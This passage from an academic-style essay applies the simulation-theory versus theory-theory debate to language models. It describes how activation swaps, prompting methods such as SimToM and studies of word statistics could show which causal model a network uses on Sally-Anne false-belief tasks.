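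$P$ is also larger than $B$, because its value is a list of events, and a transformer might not store that list in one place. It could make a filtered copy of the story, or it could mark each event as seen or unseen and have later attention heads skip the unseen ones. In the second case, no vector holds $P$, so a researcher would have to swap the marks to swap $P$.

Goldman and Gordon disagree about the last commitment, and their versions need different numbers of variables. For Goldman, the mindreader runs the simulation, looks inward to identify what kind of state has resulted, and then attributes a state of that kind to the other person. On Gordon's account, the inward look is unnecessary, because the mindreader can settle whether Sally believes that the marble is in the basket by asking, from within the simulation, whether the marble is in the basket. The equations above are Gordon's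 version. Goldman's needs a further variable $T$ for the type of state, such as belief, desire or decision, and the answer combines $T$ with the output of $g$. If every question is about belief, $T$ always has the same value and swapping it cannot change the answer, so a test of Goldman's version would have to include questions about what Sally wants or will decide.

### Is this just a theory after all?

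Daniel Dennett objected early on that simulation is a hidden form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about bridges, and he asked why pretending to have someone's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that two people work alike, unlike a person and a bridge, so one person can simulate another by running the same process instead of consulting knowledge about it.

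Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, came to think that this reply doesn't solve the simulationists' problem. On the best available definition of tacit knowledge, which the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies had developed, a person tacitly knows a theory if each of its propositions has a matching element inside her, and these elements interact causally as the propositions do logically. Heal imagines having a spare heart to experiment on. To find out what climbing three flights of stairs has done to someone's pulse, she feeds the spare heart suitable inputs and reads off 120 beats a minute. The heart's size, layout and muscle each affect a whole family of her predictions, just as an axiom would. So by this definition she has a tacit theory of hearts, and a mind that she could run offline would likewise be a tacit theory of minds.

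That definition is close to causal abstraction. Any network that passed every interchange test for the simulation model would therefore also count as tacitly knowing a theory, and the only remaining question is what the theory is about. Davies had proposed that if the mindreader imagines "the marble is in the basket" rather than "I believe that the marble is in the basket", the rules she applies are about marbles. Heal objected that she still starts with one thought about Sally's state and ends with another, and that the definition concerns exactly how the second thought depends on the first.

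On the causal model, they are talking about different parts of the same path. Any system that passes the false-belief task has a regularity about minds from $a$ to $B$, but there need not be one from $P$ to $B$. So the useful questions about a network are whether it has a $P$, and whether it processes $P$ in the same sort of way as it processes a story in which nobody believes anything.

### Heal's narrower claim

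Heal's own solution was to make a weaker claim for simulation. She allows that people may have something like a theory of general notions such as belief and desire, including the knowledge that the two tend to lead to action. But she thinks they can't have a theory detailed enough to say what a particular set of beliefs will lead to, because that would mean knowing a general theory of sensible thinking. To predict that, they have to think the thoughts themselves.

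As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, this limits simulation to steps that make sense because of their content. If you want sushi and believe you can order it by calling Yama Sushi, I can work out what you will do by reasoning from that desire and belief. But if you have taken a drug, I can't work out its effects on you by reasoning in this way, and I need to know about the drug instead.

To put this into the model, suppose that before the question someone gives Sally a pill that wipes out her memory of the day. Let $m = 1$ if she takes it and 0 if she doesn't. Then

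$$
P = f(E, a, m), \qquad B = g(P),
$$

where $f$ holds everything the mindreader knows about eyes, closed doors and pills. With $m=1$ the list is empty and $g$ returns no place at all. Only $g$ is simulation. In the full-blooded version, the mindreader could also simulate at least the part of $f$ that concerns what Sally sees.

Nichols and Stich read Heal as claiming less still. On their reading, her thesis covers only the step from thoughts that we already know someone has to further thoughts. The one-move story hardly contains such a step. If it gives us Sally's belief that the ball is in the basket, there is nothing left to simulate, and Heal's model is the explicit-belief model. The story needs another inference. Suppose the basket is in the hall and the box in the kitchen, and the question is which room Sally thinks the ball is in. Now there is a variable $H$ for the room, with

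$$
H = g(B, \text{where the containers are}),
$$

and Heal's claim is about this last function. A researcher who tests only the original question has not tested her claim on this reading.

She also came to separate two theses. The first, "off-line simulation", is a hypothesis about mechanisms. The second is that understanding others' thoughts usually requires "co-cognition", her name for thinking about the same subject matter as the other person. She holds that the second thesis is true a priori. Swapping activations can provide evidence about the hypothesis about mechanisms, but not about an a priori truth.

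Nichols and Stich reply that the thesis about co-cognition is either false or something nobody ever denied. Their example is Jack, an atheist who knows nothing about his acquaintance Pam's New Age religion. He hears that Pam believes Sam's "karma has been prigilated to his nsisim", along with half a dozen more of her beliefs in the same vocabulary. He can then work out that she also expects Sam to lose his "Clear", though he has no idea what any of it means. Heal answered that Jack at least grasps the logical form of Pam's thoughts. In a language model, $g$ should work as well on a story full of invented nouns as on one about marbles if it needs only logical form, but it should be less accurate on the invented nouns if it draws on knowledge of the subject.

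### The mixed account of Nichols and Stich

Many theorists now think that people both theorize and simulate. In their book *Mindreading* (2003), Nichols and Stich propose that we start by attributing our own beliefs to everyone. Separate processes detect signs that someone's beliefs differ from ours, for instance that she was out of the room or has said something we take to be false, and correct the attribution. We then use our own inference mechanism to work out what else she is likely to conclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia classifies this account as a hybrid in which theory is central and simulation has a supporting role.

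For the shared story, this takes two variables that the simulation model lacks. $\Delta$ is 1 if the mindreader detects a discrepancy and 0 if she doesn't, and $R$ is the replacement belief:

$$
\Delta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } a = 0 \end{cases}, \qquad
B = \begin{cases} W & \text{if } \Delta = 0 \\ R & \text{if } \Delta = 1. \end{cases}
$$

With $a=1$ there is no discrepancy, and the agent gets a copy of $W$, which is $p_2$. With $a=0$ the agent gets the replacement instead, $R = p_1$. This model also adds an arrow from $W$ to $B$. In the simulation model, $W$ and $B$ have a common source in $E$, but neither affects the other.

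The equations don't specify how the mindreader gets $R$. She could apply a law, such as "people think a thing is where they last saw it", or set $R = g(P)$. In the second case, the mixed model contains the whole simulation model and runs it only when $\Delta = 1$.

This model closely resembles Leslie's selection processor. The two compute the same thing if his true candidate is $W$, his false candidate is $R$ and the inhibition is strong enough. But Leslie's two candidates compete from the start, whereas here the mindreader doesn't have to work out $R$ until she has noticed a discrepancy.

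Simulationists also have a default. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they think that people make no adjustments until they notice a relevant difference between the other person's situation and their own. The default therefore applies to the input, and $P$ equals $E$ until the mindreader has a reason to filter it. She still computes $B$ as $g(P)$, so by default $B$ has the same value as $W$ without being copied from it.

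### Where egocentric errors come from

People often attribute to others what only they know. Simulationists count these egocentric errors as evidence for their view, since they expect a mindreader to have trouble keeping her own beliefs out of the simulation. But every model here includes a step where such an error could arise.

In the one-move story, each model can produce the wrong answer $p_2$, but through different mistakes. In the simulation model, the filter can fail, so that an event the agent missed stays in $P$, or the filter can work but the mindreader's own view can leak in afterwards, so that $B$ takes its value from $W$ instead of $g(P)$. In the mixed model, a leak from $W$ is normal, and the error occurs when $\Delta$ stays at 0. In Leslie's model, the error occurs when inhibition is too weak. The explicit-belief model has no route from $W$ to $B$, so a leak requires an extra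 arrow, but the mindreader might also misjudge what Sally saw.

They need not agree when there are more moves. Suppose the marble goes from the basket to the box and then to the drawer, and Sally sees neither move. Suppose also that the filter fails on each missed event independently, with probability $q$. If the second move stays on the list, the answer is the drawer. If only the first one stays, the answer is the box. A leak from $W$, with probability $\lambda$, can only ever produce the drawer:

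| Answer | Filter fails event by event | With $q = 0.2$ | Leak from $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket (correct) | $(1-q)^2$ | 64% | $1-\lambda$ |
| Box | $q(1-q)$ | 16% | 0% |
| Drawer (the truth) | $q$ | 20% | $\lambda$ |

A mixed model with a single $\Delta$ for the whole story behaves like the leak, so answers of "box" would count against both. Those answers would not favor simulation over theory-theory, because an explicit-belief model that updates $B$ at every event and sometimes wrongly counts an event as one Sally saw produces the same percentages as the faulty filter.

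Errors can also arise after the filter has selected the right inputs. Perner (1994) describes five- and six-year-olds who correctly answered one question about a boy named John, which he takes to show that they had the right pretend inputs. Yet they tended to say that John would answer no if asked whether he knew where the chocolates were. A child who had the right $P$ and ran her own reasoning on it should have got this right too. Gordon disputed the implications of this result on theoretical grounds, and Harris disputed them on methodological grounds.

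### Two prompts that write the pretend input down

In a person, and in most uses of a language model, $P$ is hidden, if it exists at all. Two prompting methods get a model to write out something like $P$ as text.

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents the older one, SimToM, which uses two separate prompts. The first gives the model the story and asks which events a character knows about. The second gives it only the resulting list and asks the original question. If Jim puts a ball in the box and Avi moves it to the basket while Jim isn't looking, the second prompt should contain just "Jim put the ball in the box" and then ask "Where does Jim think the ball is?" This matches the simulation model almost line for line, with the first prompt producing $P$ and the second computing $g(P)$.

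Wilf and colleagues tried it on four models that newer ones have long since overtaken, using two collections of Sally-Anne-style stories, BigToM and ToMi. Each question had two possible answers. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on false-belief questions:

| Method | BigToM | ToMi |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 41% | 67.25% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 56.25% | 34% |
| SimToM | 70.5% | 81% |
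| Both SimToM steps in a single prompt | 50.75% | 58.75% |
| Two prompts, with general reasoning in place of the filter | 37.25% | 31.75% |
| SimToM with three worked examples of filtering | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| SimToM with a filter written by people | 96% | 96% |

With SimToM, GPT-4 went from 25.5% to 87.75% on ToMi but barely changed on BigToM, whose stories GPT-4 had helped write. The larger of two Llama 2 models did slightly worse on ToMi's false-belief questions with SimToM than with the plain question.

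The comparison with general reasoning shows that using two prompts is not enough and that the filter matters. The single-prompt version shows that removing the full story also matters. When the story stayed in the prompt, the model often answered with the true state of affairs. Either a faulty filter or a leak from $W$ would produce such answers.

But once Avi's move is gone, the story mentions only one place, so a model could answer the second prompt correctly by ignoring the words "does Jim think" and reporting where the ball is. The 96% with human filters therefore shows that GPT-3.5 could compute $g$, which is ordinary reading comprehension. All the mindreading is in the first prompt, and "Which events does Jim know about?" is already a question about a mental state. GPT-3.5 might have answered it by simulation, by a law about seeing and knowing, or by a simple rule about who was in the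 room.

Taking someone's perspective also involves more than deleting events. Wilf and colleagues tried 30 questions about everyday texts, including a blog post about a love interest who hadn't answered a message. GPT-3.5's version of the love interest's perspective included being busy with schoolwork, a good guess from a passing mention of studying. In other cases it made things up. Both the guesses and the inventions put events in $P$ that are not in $E$, so no filter could have produced it.

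Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, drop the filter altogether. Their method, Shoes-of-Others prefilling, fixes the first words of the model's own output as "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", with the name of whichever character the question is about, and lets the model carry on from there. The full story stays in view. They chose two benchmarks in which the state of the world doesn't change, ToMATO (conversations) and ToMBench (short narratives), so their results are not about the one-move story. The questions cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, and guessing would give 25%. Average accuracy on questions about what one character thinks, wants or feels was:

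| Model and benchmark | Plain question | "Let's think step-by-step" as the opening | Shoes-of-Others opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ToMATO | 54.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, ToMBench | 49.2% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, ToMATO | 81.4% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, ToMBench | 66.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |

On ToMATO, the 8B model gained nearly 13 points with the Shoes-of-Others opening and about nine with an opening that doesn't mention perspectives. On harder ToMATO questions, about one character's mistaken view of another's state of mind, the opening that doesn't mention perspectives did as well as the Shoes-of-Others one (51.2% against 50.6%).

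Shinoda and colleagues also removed the name from the opening. The 8B model's accuracy on ToMATO fell from 62.8% to 29.4% with "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", and to 16.2% with "Let's put ourselves in shoes of others". They conclude that the name is needed to guide the reasoning. They may be right, but the two openings without a name mean the same thing, yet their accuracies differ by 13 points, and 16.2% is well below chance. A model that had merely lost track of whose perspective to take should not do worse than chance. It seems more likely that the odd wording disrupted the output in some other way, in which case the drop is weak evidence about perspective-taking.

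Neither method shows that a language model simulates when nobody asks it to. In SimToM, the researchers enforce the commitments from outside. They make $P$ a separate text, use the same network for both steps, keep the true state of affairs out of the second prompt, and word the question so that it assigns the result to Jim. Shoes-of-Others prefilling enforces less, but it still supplies the first sentence of the reasoning. A gain from either method shows that the model can follow the procedure when prompted. If anything, it is weak evidence that the unprompted model was not already simulating, or was doing so badly.

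## Writing the rivals that need no concept of belief

Every model so far has a variable for what the agent believes, whether its value comes from a law, a simulation or an inhibited default. If a researcher tests only models like these, one of them will fit the network best even if the network does nothing that involves belief. A high IIA for the explicit-belief model is poor evidence for theory-theory if a rule with no belief variable predicts the same answer after every swap. The researcher therefore has to write down these simpler rules as carefully as the other models.

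### Access rules

The simplest procedure that passes the false-belief task maps what the agent saw directly to a place. Its one intermediate variable, $V = a$, records whether she saw the move. The answer is $p_2$ if $V = 1$ and $p_1$ if $V = 0$.

The psychologist William Fabricius thinks that four- and five-year-olds pass the task with a rule of this sort, which he calls perceptual access reasoning. According to Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, the rule is that seeing leads to knowing, people who can't see something don't know about it, and people who don't know always do the wrong thing. With only two places, the wrong thing is going to the old one. When Fabricius's team added a third place, the children guessed between the two empty ones. So "answer with the first place" and "answer with a wrong place" are different causal models that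 the one-move story can't distinguish.

The two rules also differ if Sally watches the move, leaves and comes back. The first-place rule correctly predicts that she'll look in the new place, because she saw the marble moved there. Fabricius's rule predicts that she'll look in the old one, because she can't see the marble in its box when she returns. Children who have just begun to pass false-belief tasks do start to fail some true-belief tasks like this. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, think this happens because the question is so trivial that it confuses children. In their experiment, some of the stories had one character with a true belief and another with a false one, which made the true-belief question worth asking. Fabricius's rule gets only one of the two characters right. But among children who had passed a separate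 false-belief task, every age group got at least 75% of the true-belief questions right. This counts against the rule, though the analysis was exploratory and the main results partly supported both sides.

The rule is also hard to state precisely. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, ask whether blinking or briefly turning one's head interrupts access. Anyone who writes the rule as a causal model has to decide what sets $V$ to 0.

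### Registration

Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, propose something between a behaviour rule and a concept of belief. Reasoning about beliefs seems to take years to develop and to be hard work even for adults, yet infants pass some false-belief tasks and adults keep up with one another in conversation. Apperly and Butterfill explain this by proposing that people have two systems, one flexible but effortful and the other fast but limited. They compare this to number, where infants can keep exact track of only three or four objects and adults have the same limit when they can't count.

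In their account, the fast system tracks *registrations* instead of beliefs. Each individual has a field, a region of space centred on her, and she encounters an object at a location when it is in her field. She registers the object at that location if she encountered it there and has not since encountered it anywhere else. None of these definitions uses a psychological term. But a registration can be wrong, because the object may have moved since she encountered it. The registration also determines where she will go to act on the object.

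With $e_t = 1$ if she encounters the object after move $t$ and 0 otherwise, the model is

$$
R_t = \begin{cases} W_t & \text{if } e_t = 1 \\ R_{t-1} & \text{if } e_t = 0, \end{cases}
\qquad A = R_t .
$$

This is the law for $B$ from the explicit-belief model, with a different letter. The two models agree at every step as long as the story contains only moves that the agent sees or misses. In the one-move story, $B$ holds only a place, so nothing there requires it to be a belief. The models differ in what else the variable would need to hold.

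Registrations relate an agent to objects and properties, and they can't express everything a proposition can. Apperly and Butterfill rule out contents that need quantifiers, such as "There is no red ball in the cupboard". They think such a system might track large melons and yellow melons, but probably not large yellow melons. A registration also can't distinguish an object from the way someone thinks of it.

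Cognition and Culture's *Do we use different tools to mindread a defendant and a goalkeeper?* describes an experiment by Low and Watts that relies on this last limit. A puppet is blue on one side and red on the other, but the agent, who prefers blue things, doesn't know this. The puppet goes into the right-hand box and then into the left-hand one. Suppose the agent sees its blue side as it enters the right-hand box and its red side as it enters the left-hand one. She should think there are two puppets and look for the blue one on the right. But there is only one object to register, and she last encountered it on the left.

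Testing a language model requires a version in words. Suppose Marta sees her new neighbour in a café in the morning. Later she sees a man in a hat and scarf enter the library and doesn't realize he is her neighbour. Where does she think her neighbour is? Someone who attributes beliefs to her should answer "the café", while the registration model gives "the library".

### General tracking of outdated representations

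Many things can go out of date, including a belief about where the marble is once it has been moved. Deborah Zaitchik's false-photograph task, published in 1990, tested whether young children have trouble with beliefs in particular or with representations in general. She had described it in her doctoral thesis, *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989). In one version, Bert puts Rubber Duckie on the bed and takes a Polaroid. Ernie then moves her to the bathtub. The experimenter holds the photograph with its back to the child and asks, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?"

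Photographs were no easier than beliefs. Four-year-olds did well on the belief stories but were at chance on the photographs, and only five-year-olds did better. In a second experiment, the experimenter first asked where the object was now and where it had been when the puppets took the picture. Four-year-olds then got 72% of the photograph questions right, against 94% for beliefs. Zaitchik-Samet concluded that younger children's difficulty with false beliefs is a symptom of a larger problem with representations. The gap at age four fits less well with a single shared ability, unless photographs are harder for some other reason. A photograph also isn't false in the way a belief can be, since it still correctly shows where Duckie was when Bert took it.

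For a causal model, the useful idea is a single divergence signal $M$ for all such cases. It is 1 if a representation missed a change in the world and 0 if it took the change in:

$$
\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{the old value} & \text{if } M = 1 \\ \text{the current value} & \text{if } M = 0. \end{cases}
$$

The representation could be Sally's belief, Bert's photograph, or a program variable that holds a copy of a list made before the list changed. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports evidence for a signal of this kind in the attention heads of two language models.

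On the one-move story, this is the same model as the first-place access rule. Sally's belief can reflect the change only if she sees the move, so $M = 1 - V$. The old value is $p_1$ and the current value is $p_2$. Swaps can't distinguish the models either. Suppose that in the original story Sally sees her marble move from the basket to the box, and in the counterfactual story John misses his keys being moved from the drawer to the shelf. Copying either John's $V = 0$ or his $M = 1$ into Sally's story changes the answer to "basket". The pointer version of the explicit-belief model gives the same result, because its $K$ is $V + 1$. The IIA will be the same whether a researcher who finds the right activations calls them "access", "divergence" or "belief pointer".

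A story can separate the access rule from general tracking by having the agent miss the move but hear about it. For example, Anne moves the marble to the box while Sally is out, then phones to tell her. Sally hasn't seen the move, but her belief is up to date.

| Story (the marble starts in the basket) | First-place rule | Registration | General tracking | Explicit belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally misses the move to the box | basket | basket | basket | basket |
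| She misses it, but Anne phones to tell her | basket | basket | box | box |
| She sees the move to the box but misses a second move, to the drawer | basket | box | box | box |
| Someone photographs the marble before the move to the box. Where is it in the picture? | no answer | no answer | basket | no answer |

Some of these entries involve a choice. The explicit-belief model needs an extra law about testimony, and the third entry for general tracking assumes that the "old value" is the last value that updated Sally's belief. A phone call can't update Sally's registration because registration, by definition, requires the object to be in her field.

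A defender of the access rule could change "saw the move" to "saw or heard about the move". That handles the phone story, but not one in which Anne lies and says she put the marble in the drawer. Sally should then look in the drawer, where the marble has never been. The rule can't produce that answer because it only chooses between the marble's first place and its current one. Zaitchik-Samet tested three-year-olds with stories about lies. The children attributed the false belief correctly if they had only heard where the object really was, but not if they had seen it there.

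### Word statistics

The procedures so far all track events. A network might instead rely on words that tend to go with one answer. The simplest such rule gives the old place if the question contains "thinks" and the new place if it contains "looks for". Another gives whichever place the story mentioned last.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models from five families on stories that control for both. In each of the 12 scenarios, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each scenario had 16 versions, which varied whether the first character was present for the move, whether the last sentence said that he "thinks" the object is somewhere or that he "looks for" it, which place the text mentioned first, and which it mentioned last. The text mentioned each place twice. The verb rule and the last-mention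 rule each give the right answer for exactly half of the 192 passages.

Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two places as the next words. In 14 of the 41 models, these probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models, variants of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%. In an earlier study, 613 people each completed one passage, and 82.7% of them were right. Among the models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an increase in accuracy of about eight percentage points.

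People and most of the models also leaned further towards the old place after "thinks" than after "looks for". Trott and colleagues suggest that saying "John thinks it's in the box" hints that it isn't. The verb's effect on people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models, whereas what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model. Word statistics could therefore explain the verb's effect on people, but these results are no evidence that they explain all of the effect of what the character had seen.

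Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran 17 open models on the same passages. Their accuracies for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining show how often each size of the model named the old place:

| | "thinks", missed the move | "thinks", saw the move | action verb, missed the move | action verb, saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
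| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Verb rule alone | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

For the 13B model, the verb matters more than what the character saw. After "thinks", the share of old-place answers is only 13 percentage points higher when the character missed the move. The model scores 94% on false-belief stories with "thinks", but the verb rule alone would score 100%, so a test with only these stories can't show that the model has a belief variable. The verb rule describes the 32B model less well, because what the character saw has a larger effect there than the verb.

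Kouwenhoven and colleagues also steered the 7B model's instruction-tuned variant by adding the difference in activations between the "thinks" and action-verb versions while it processed the action-verb stories. The model then named the old place more often, which made it more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when he had seen it.

In one of the stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) changed the last sentence of such stories to be about the character who had moved the object. After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", OLMo 2 13B tended to favour the garage, although Marta had put the wine in the fridge. It did so more strongly when David had missed the move. The verb rule explains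 the mistake but not why it depends on whether David saw the move. A divergence signal that isn't tied to a particular character could explain both, if the verb made the model rely on it more.

None of these studies included the leading closed models, which are far stronger, so the studies don't show how much the verb matters for those models. Such models could take a different shortcut by recognizing the famous test and giving its well-known answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models sometimes remark that a story is a classic false-belief test. Its author doubts that recognizing the test explains their success, because the models also improved on other kinds of task.

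Altered stories can reveal this shortcut, for instance when a small change removes the character's false belief. But a model can fail them for other reasons. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), many such errors come from misunderstanding the situation rather than from an inability to represent beliefs.

### Would any of these count as mindreading?

The verb rule would not, since it ignores the agent altogether. The other models are harder to classify.

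Apperly and Butterfill quote a criterion from Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, who are sceptical about mindreading in animals. It requires a mindreader to produce information specific to another agent's cognitive perspective and use it to predict what the agent will do. The access rule doesn't meet this criterion, because it derives a place from an event without representing how things are according to Sally. General tracking faces a stronger objection, because it handles Sally, a Polaroid and a copied list in the same way. Working out what an old Polaroid shows isn't mindreading, so it is hard to see why the same steps would be mindreading when applied to Sally.

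The best reply is that the subject matter of a process doesn't depend on whether the process has other uses. People count votes with the same arithmetic they use to count sheep, but they are still counting votes. General tracking also needs something to set $M$, and this step can't be the same for everything. A phone call can update Sally's belief, but it can't update a photograph. A system that gets such cases right has some information about how people, as opposed to pictures, become up to date.

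The case for counting the tracking of registrations as mindreading is stronger still. A registration belongs to a particular agent, persists when the object is out of sight, can be mistaken, and can be used to predict where the agent will go. If tracking registrations isn't mindreading, then much of what infants and chimpanzees do, and perhaps much of what adults do in conversation, isn't either. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* discusses the pair's later name for such a system, a "minimal theory of mind", which tracks perceptions, knowledge and beliefs without representing propositional attitudes as such. That description seems fair, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the system has the concept of belief.

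Penn and Povinelli's criterion also suggests checking what the system represents about the agent. In one experiment that Apperly and Butterfill describe, adults had to say how many objects they could see, and they were slower when a computer-generated figure saw fewer. A rule linking one behaviour to another doesn't represent how many objects the figure sees, so it gives no second number to interfere with their own count. In a network, the corresponding question is whether the agent's variable holds a place or only a yes or no. If it is a registration that holds the place, copying it from John's story into Sally's should make the network answer "drawer", whereas the access rule predicts "basket".

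## Checking whether the rival models predict different outcomes

Before experimenting on a network, a researcher can work out on paper what answer each model predicts when the value of any of its variables is copied from one story into another. This check is useful because some rival models predict the same answer after every such swap, so patching cannot distinguish them.

### One pair of stories

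In the original story, someone puts a marble in the basket and moves it to the box, and Sally misses the move. The answer is "basket". In the counterfactual story, someone puts keys in the drawer and moves them to the shelf while John watches. The answer is "shelf". Both questions ask where the character thinks the thing is. The researcher now copies one variable from John's story into Sally's:

| Variable copied | Models that contain it | Sally's value | John's value | New answer |
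|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the agent has in mind ($B$, or the registration $R_t$) | explicit belief with contents, simulation, mixed, selection processor, registration | basket | shelf | shelf |
| Pretend input $P$, as a list of places | simulation | basket | drawer, shelf | shelf |
| Pretend input, as marks on the two events | simulation | seen, unseen | seen, seen | box |
| Pointer $K$ | explicit belief with a pointer | 1 | 2 | box |
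| Access $V$ | access rule | 0 | 1 | box |
| Divergence $M$, discrepancy $\Delta$ or inhibition $I$ | general tracking, mixed, selection processor | 1 | 0 | box |
| False-belief candidate $C_F$ | selection processor | basket | drawer | drawer |
| The network's own view, $W$ | simulation, mixed | box | shelf | basket |

"Box" is the most informative answer here because neither story produces it alone. To produce it, the network has to combine the fact that John saw the move with the places in Sally's story.

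"Shelf" is weaker evidence, because the network also gives that answer for John's story. A researcher who patched the end of the text, where the network is about to output "shelf", would get the same result without having found a belief. Changing Sally's question to ask where the marble really is helps distinguish the two cases. Copying John's belief should then leave the answer at "box", while copying his answer should still give "shelf".

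The prediction in the "drawer" row holds only if the false-belief candidate is the object's first location. Leslie describes the candidate as the place where the agent last saw the object. John last saw his keys on the shelf, so Leslie's description gives the prediction "shelf", and this pair no longer distinguishes the candidate from the belief.

The choice of who sees what matters too. These are the predictions for all four combinations, with the candidate again taken as the first place:

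| Sally | John | No swap | Copy the believed place | Copy divergence or inhibition | Copy the first-place candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| misses the move | misses the move | basket | drawer | basket | drawer |
| misses the move | sees the move | basket | shelf | box | drawer |
| sees the move | misses the move | box | drawer | basket | box |
| sees the move | sees the move | box | shelf | box | box |

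Only the second row gives three different predictions that all differ from the answer without a swap.

### What separates and what doesn't

The swaps can distinguish a variable that holds a place from one that selects between places, but this gives limited evidence about which model is right. Every model takes as input whether the agent saw the move, and copying that input also gives "box", even in the version of the explicit-belief model that stores contents. A location where the swap gives "box" may therefore hold only the network's record that someone was in the room. Several models also contain both kinds of variable. In the selection processor, a swap should give "box" at the inhibition step and "shelf" once the processor has chosen a place, so finding "box" and then "shelf" rules out very little.

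Other pairs distinguish some of the models that the first table groups together. Suppose John misses the move to the shelf but Anne phones to tell him, so his $V$ and $M$ are both 0. Copying $V$ into Sally's story leaves the answer as "basket", while copying $M$ changes it to "box".

The mixed model and the simulation model predict different answers if the stories swap roles. John's story is now the original, with "shelf" as its answer, and we copy in the network's own view of where Sally's marble is, which is the box. In the mixed model, John's belief is a copy of the network's own view, because nothing sets him apart, so the answer changes to "box". In the simulation model, the network works out his belief separately, so the answer stays "shelf". The explicit-belief model could predict either answer. Its law for one move takes the new place directly from the story, which gives "shelf",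 but its law for many moves sets $B_t$ to $W_t$ whenever the agent is watching, which gives "box".

Leslie's model also predicts that John's story contains a false-belief candidate to copy, even though John saw everything. The mixed model doesn't require one, because nothing in his story makes a replacement belief necessary.

That leaves theory-theory and simulation, and both can include the pretend input. A theory-theorist can hold that people remember which events Sally saw and apply a law to that list when someone asks. Only the simulationist claims that the step after the pretend input is the mindreader's *own* reasoning.

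### One function, two variables

The simulation model represents this claim by using the same letter twice, in $W = g(E)$ and $B = g(P)$. But a function in a causal model specifies only which output goes with each input, so the repeated letter doesn't show whether one component computes both values. In the equality circuit from Geiger and colleagues, for example, $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$ all have the same function. The same causal model describes a chip with three comparators and a chip with one comparator that handles the first pair, then the second pair, then the two results. Any swap of values therefore gives the same result on both chips.

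The chips do behave differently if a comparator breaks. Suppose it becomes an AND gate, which returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and the chip's input is (0, 1, 0, 1). Neither pair matches, so a working chip has $B_1 = B_2 = 0$ and outputs 1. On the chip with three comparators, breaking the one for $B_2$ doesn't change the output, because $B_2$ is still 0 and $C$ still compares two equal values. The chip with one comparator outputs 0, because it also uses the broken comparator for the last step, where both inputs are 0.

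"The same reasoning used twice" and "a separate copy of the same reasoning" likewise describe one causal model. In the worked pair, swapping $B$ gives "shelf" under both descriptions, and they will agree on every other pair too. If the simulation model gets a perfect IIA, so does a theory-theory model whose law for beliefs matches $g$. This follows from the definition, so a more precise way of finding $B$ wouldn't help distinguish them.

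The broken comparator does point to something that would. The fault changes a function instead of a value, so the researcher needs a variable for the condition of the machinery. Let $\theta$ be the state of the network's own reasoning and $\varphi$ the state of whatever works out the agent's belief:

$$
W = g_{\theta}(E), \qquad B = g_{\varphi}(P).
$$

On the simulation account, $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are one variable, and changing it affects both $W$ and $B$. On the other account, they are two variables that normally have the same value, and changing $\theta$ affects only $W$. A swap can therefore distinguish between the two causal models.

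### The older argument about copies

Philosophers had already argued over whether there is one copy or two. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, used this question to distinguish the theories. In their view, theory-theory is right if people predict each other with a tacit theory stored outside their own practical reasoning system. Although they favoured theory-theory, they were prepared to concede that simulation theory is right if people use one system both to make decisions and to predict others. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, pointed out that a theory-theorist might therefore have to claim that we have two copies of the same theory, one for making our own decisions and one for interpreting other people.

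Heal had a low opinion of this distinction. It implies that someone who predicts others by taking part of her only mind offline has no theory, while someone who uses a second mind kept for the purpose does have one. Heal doubted that anything central to the philosophy of mind could depend on that difference.

A test for this question comes from the philosophy of language. In 1981 Gareth Evans asked what could make it true that a speaker tacitly knows one theory of her language and not another with the same consequences. His example was a language with 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. He compared two theories that assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences. The first lists the meaning of each sentence separately. The second gives a meaning to each name and each predicate and adds a rule for combining them.

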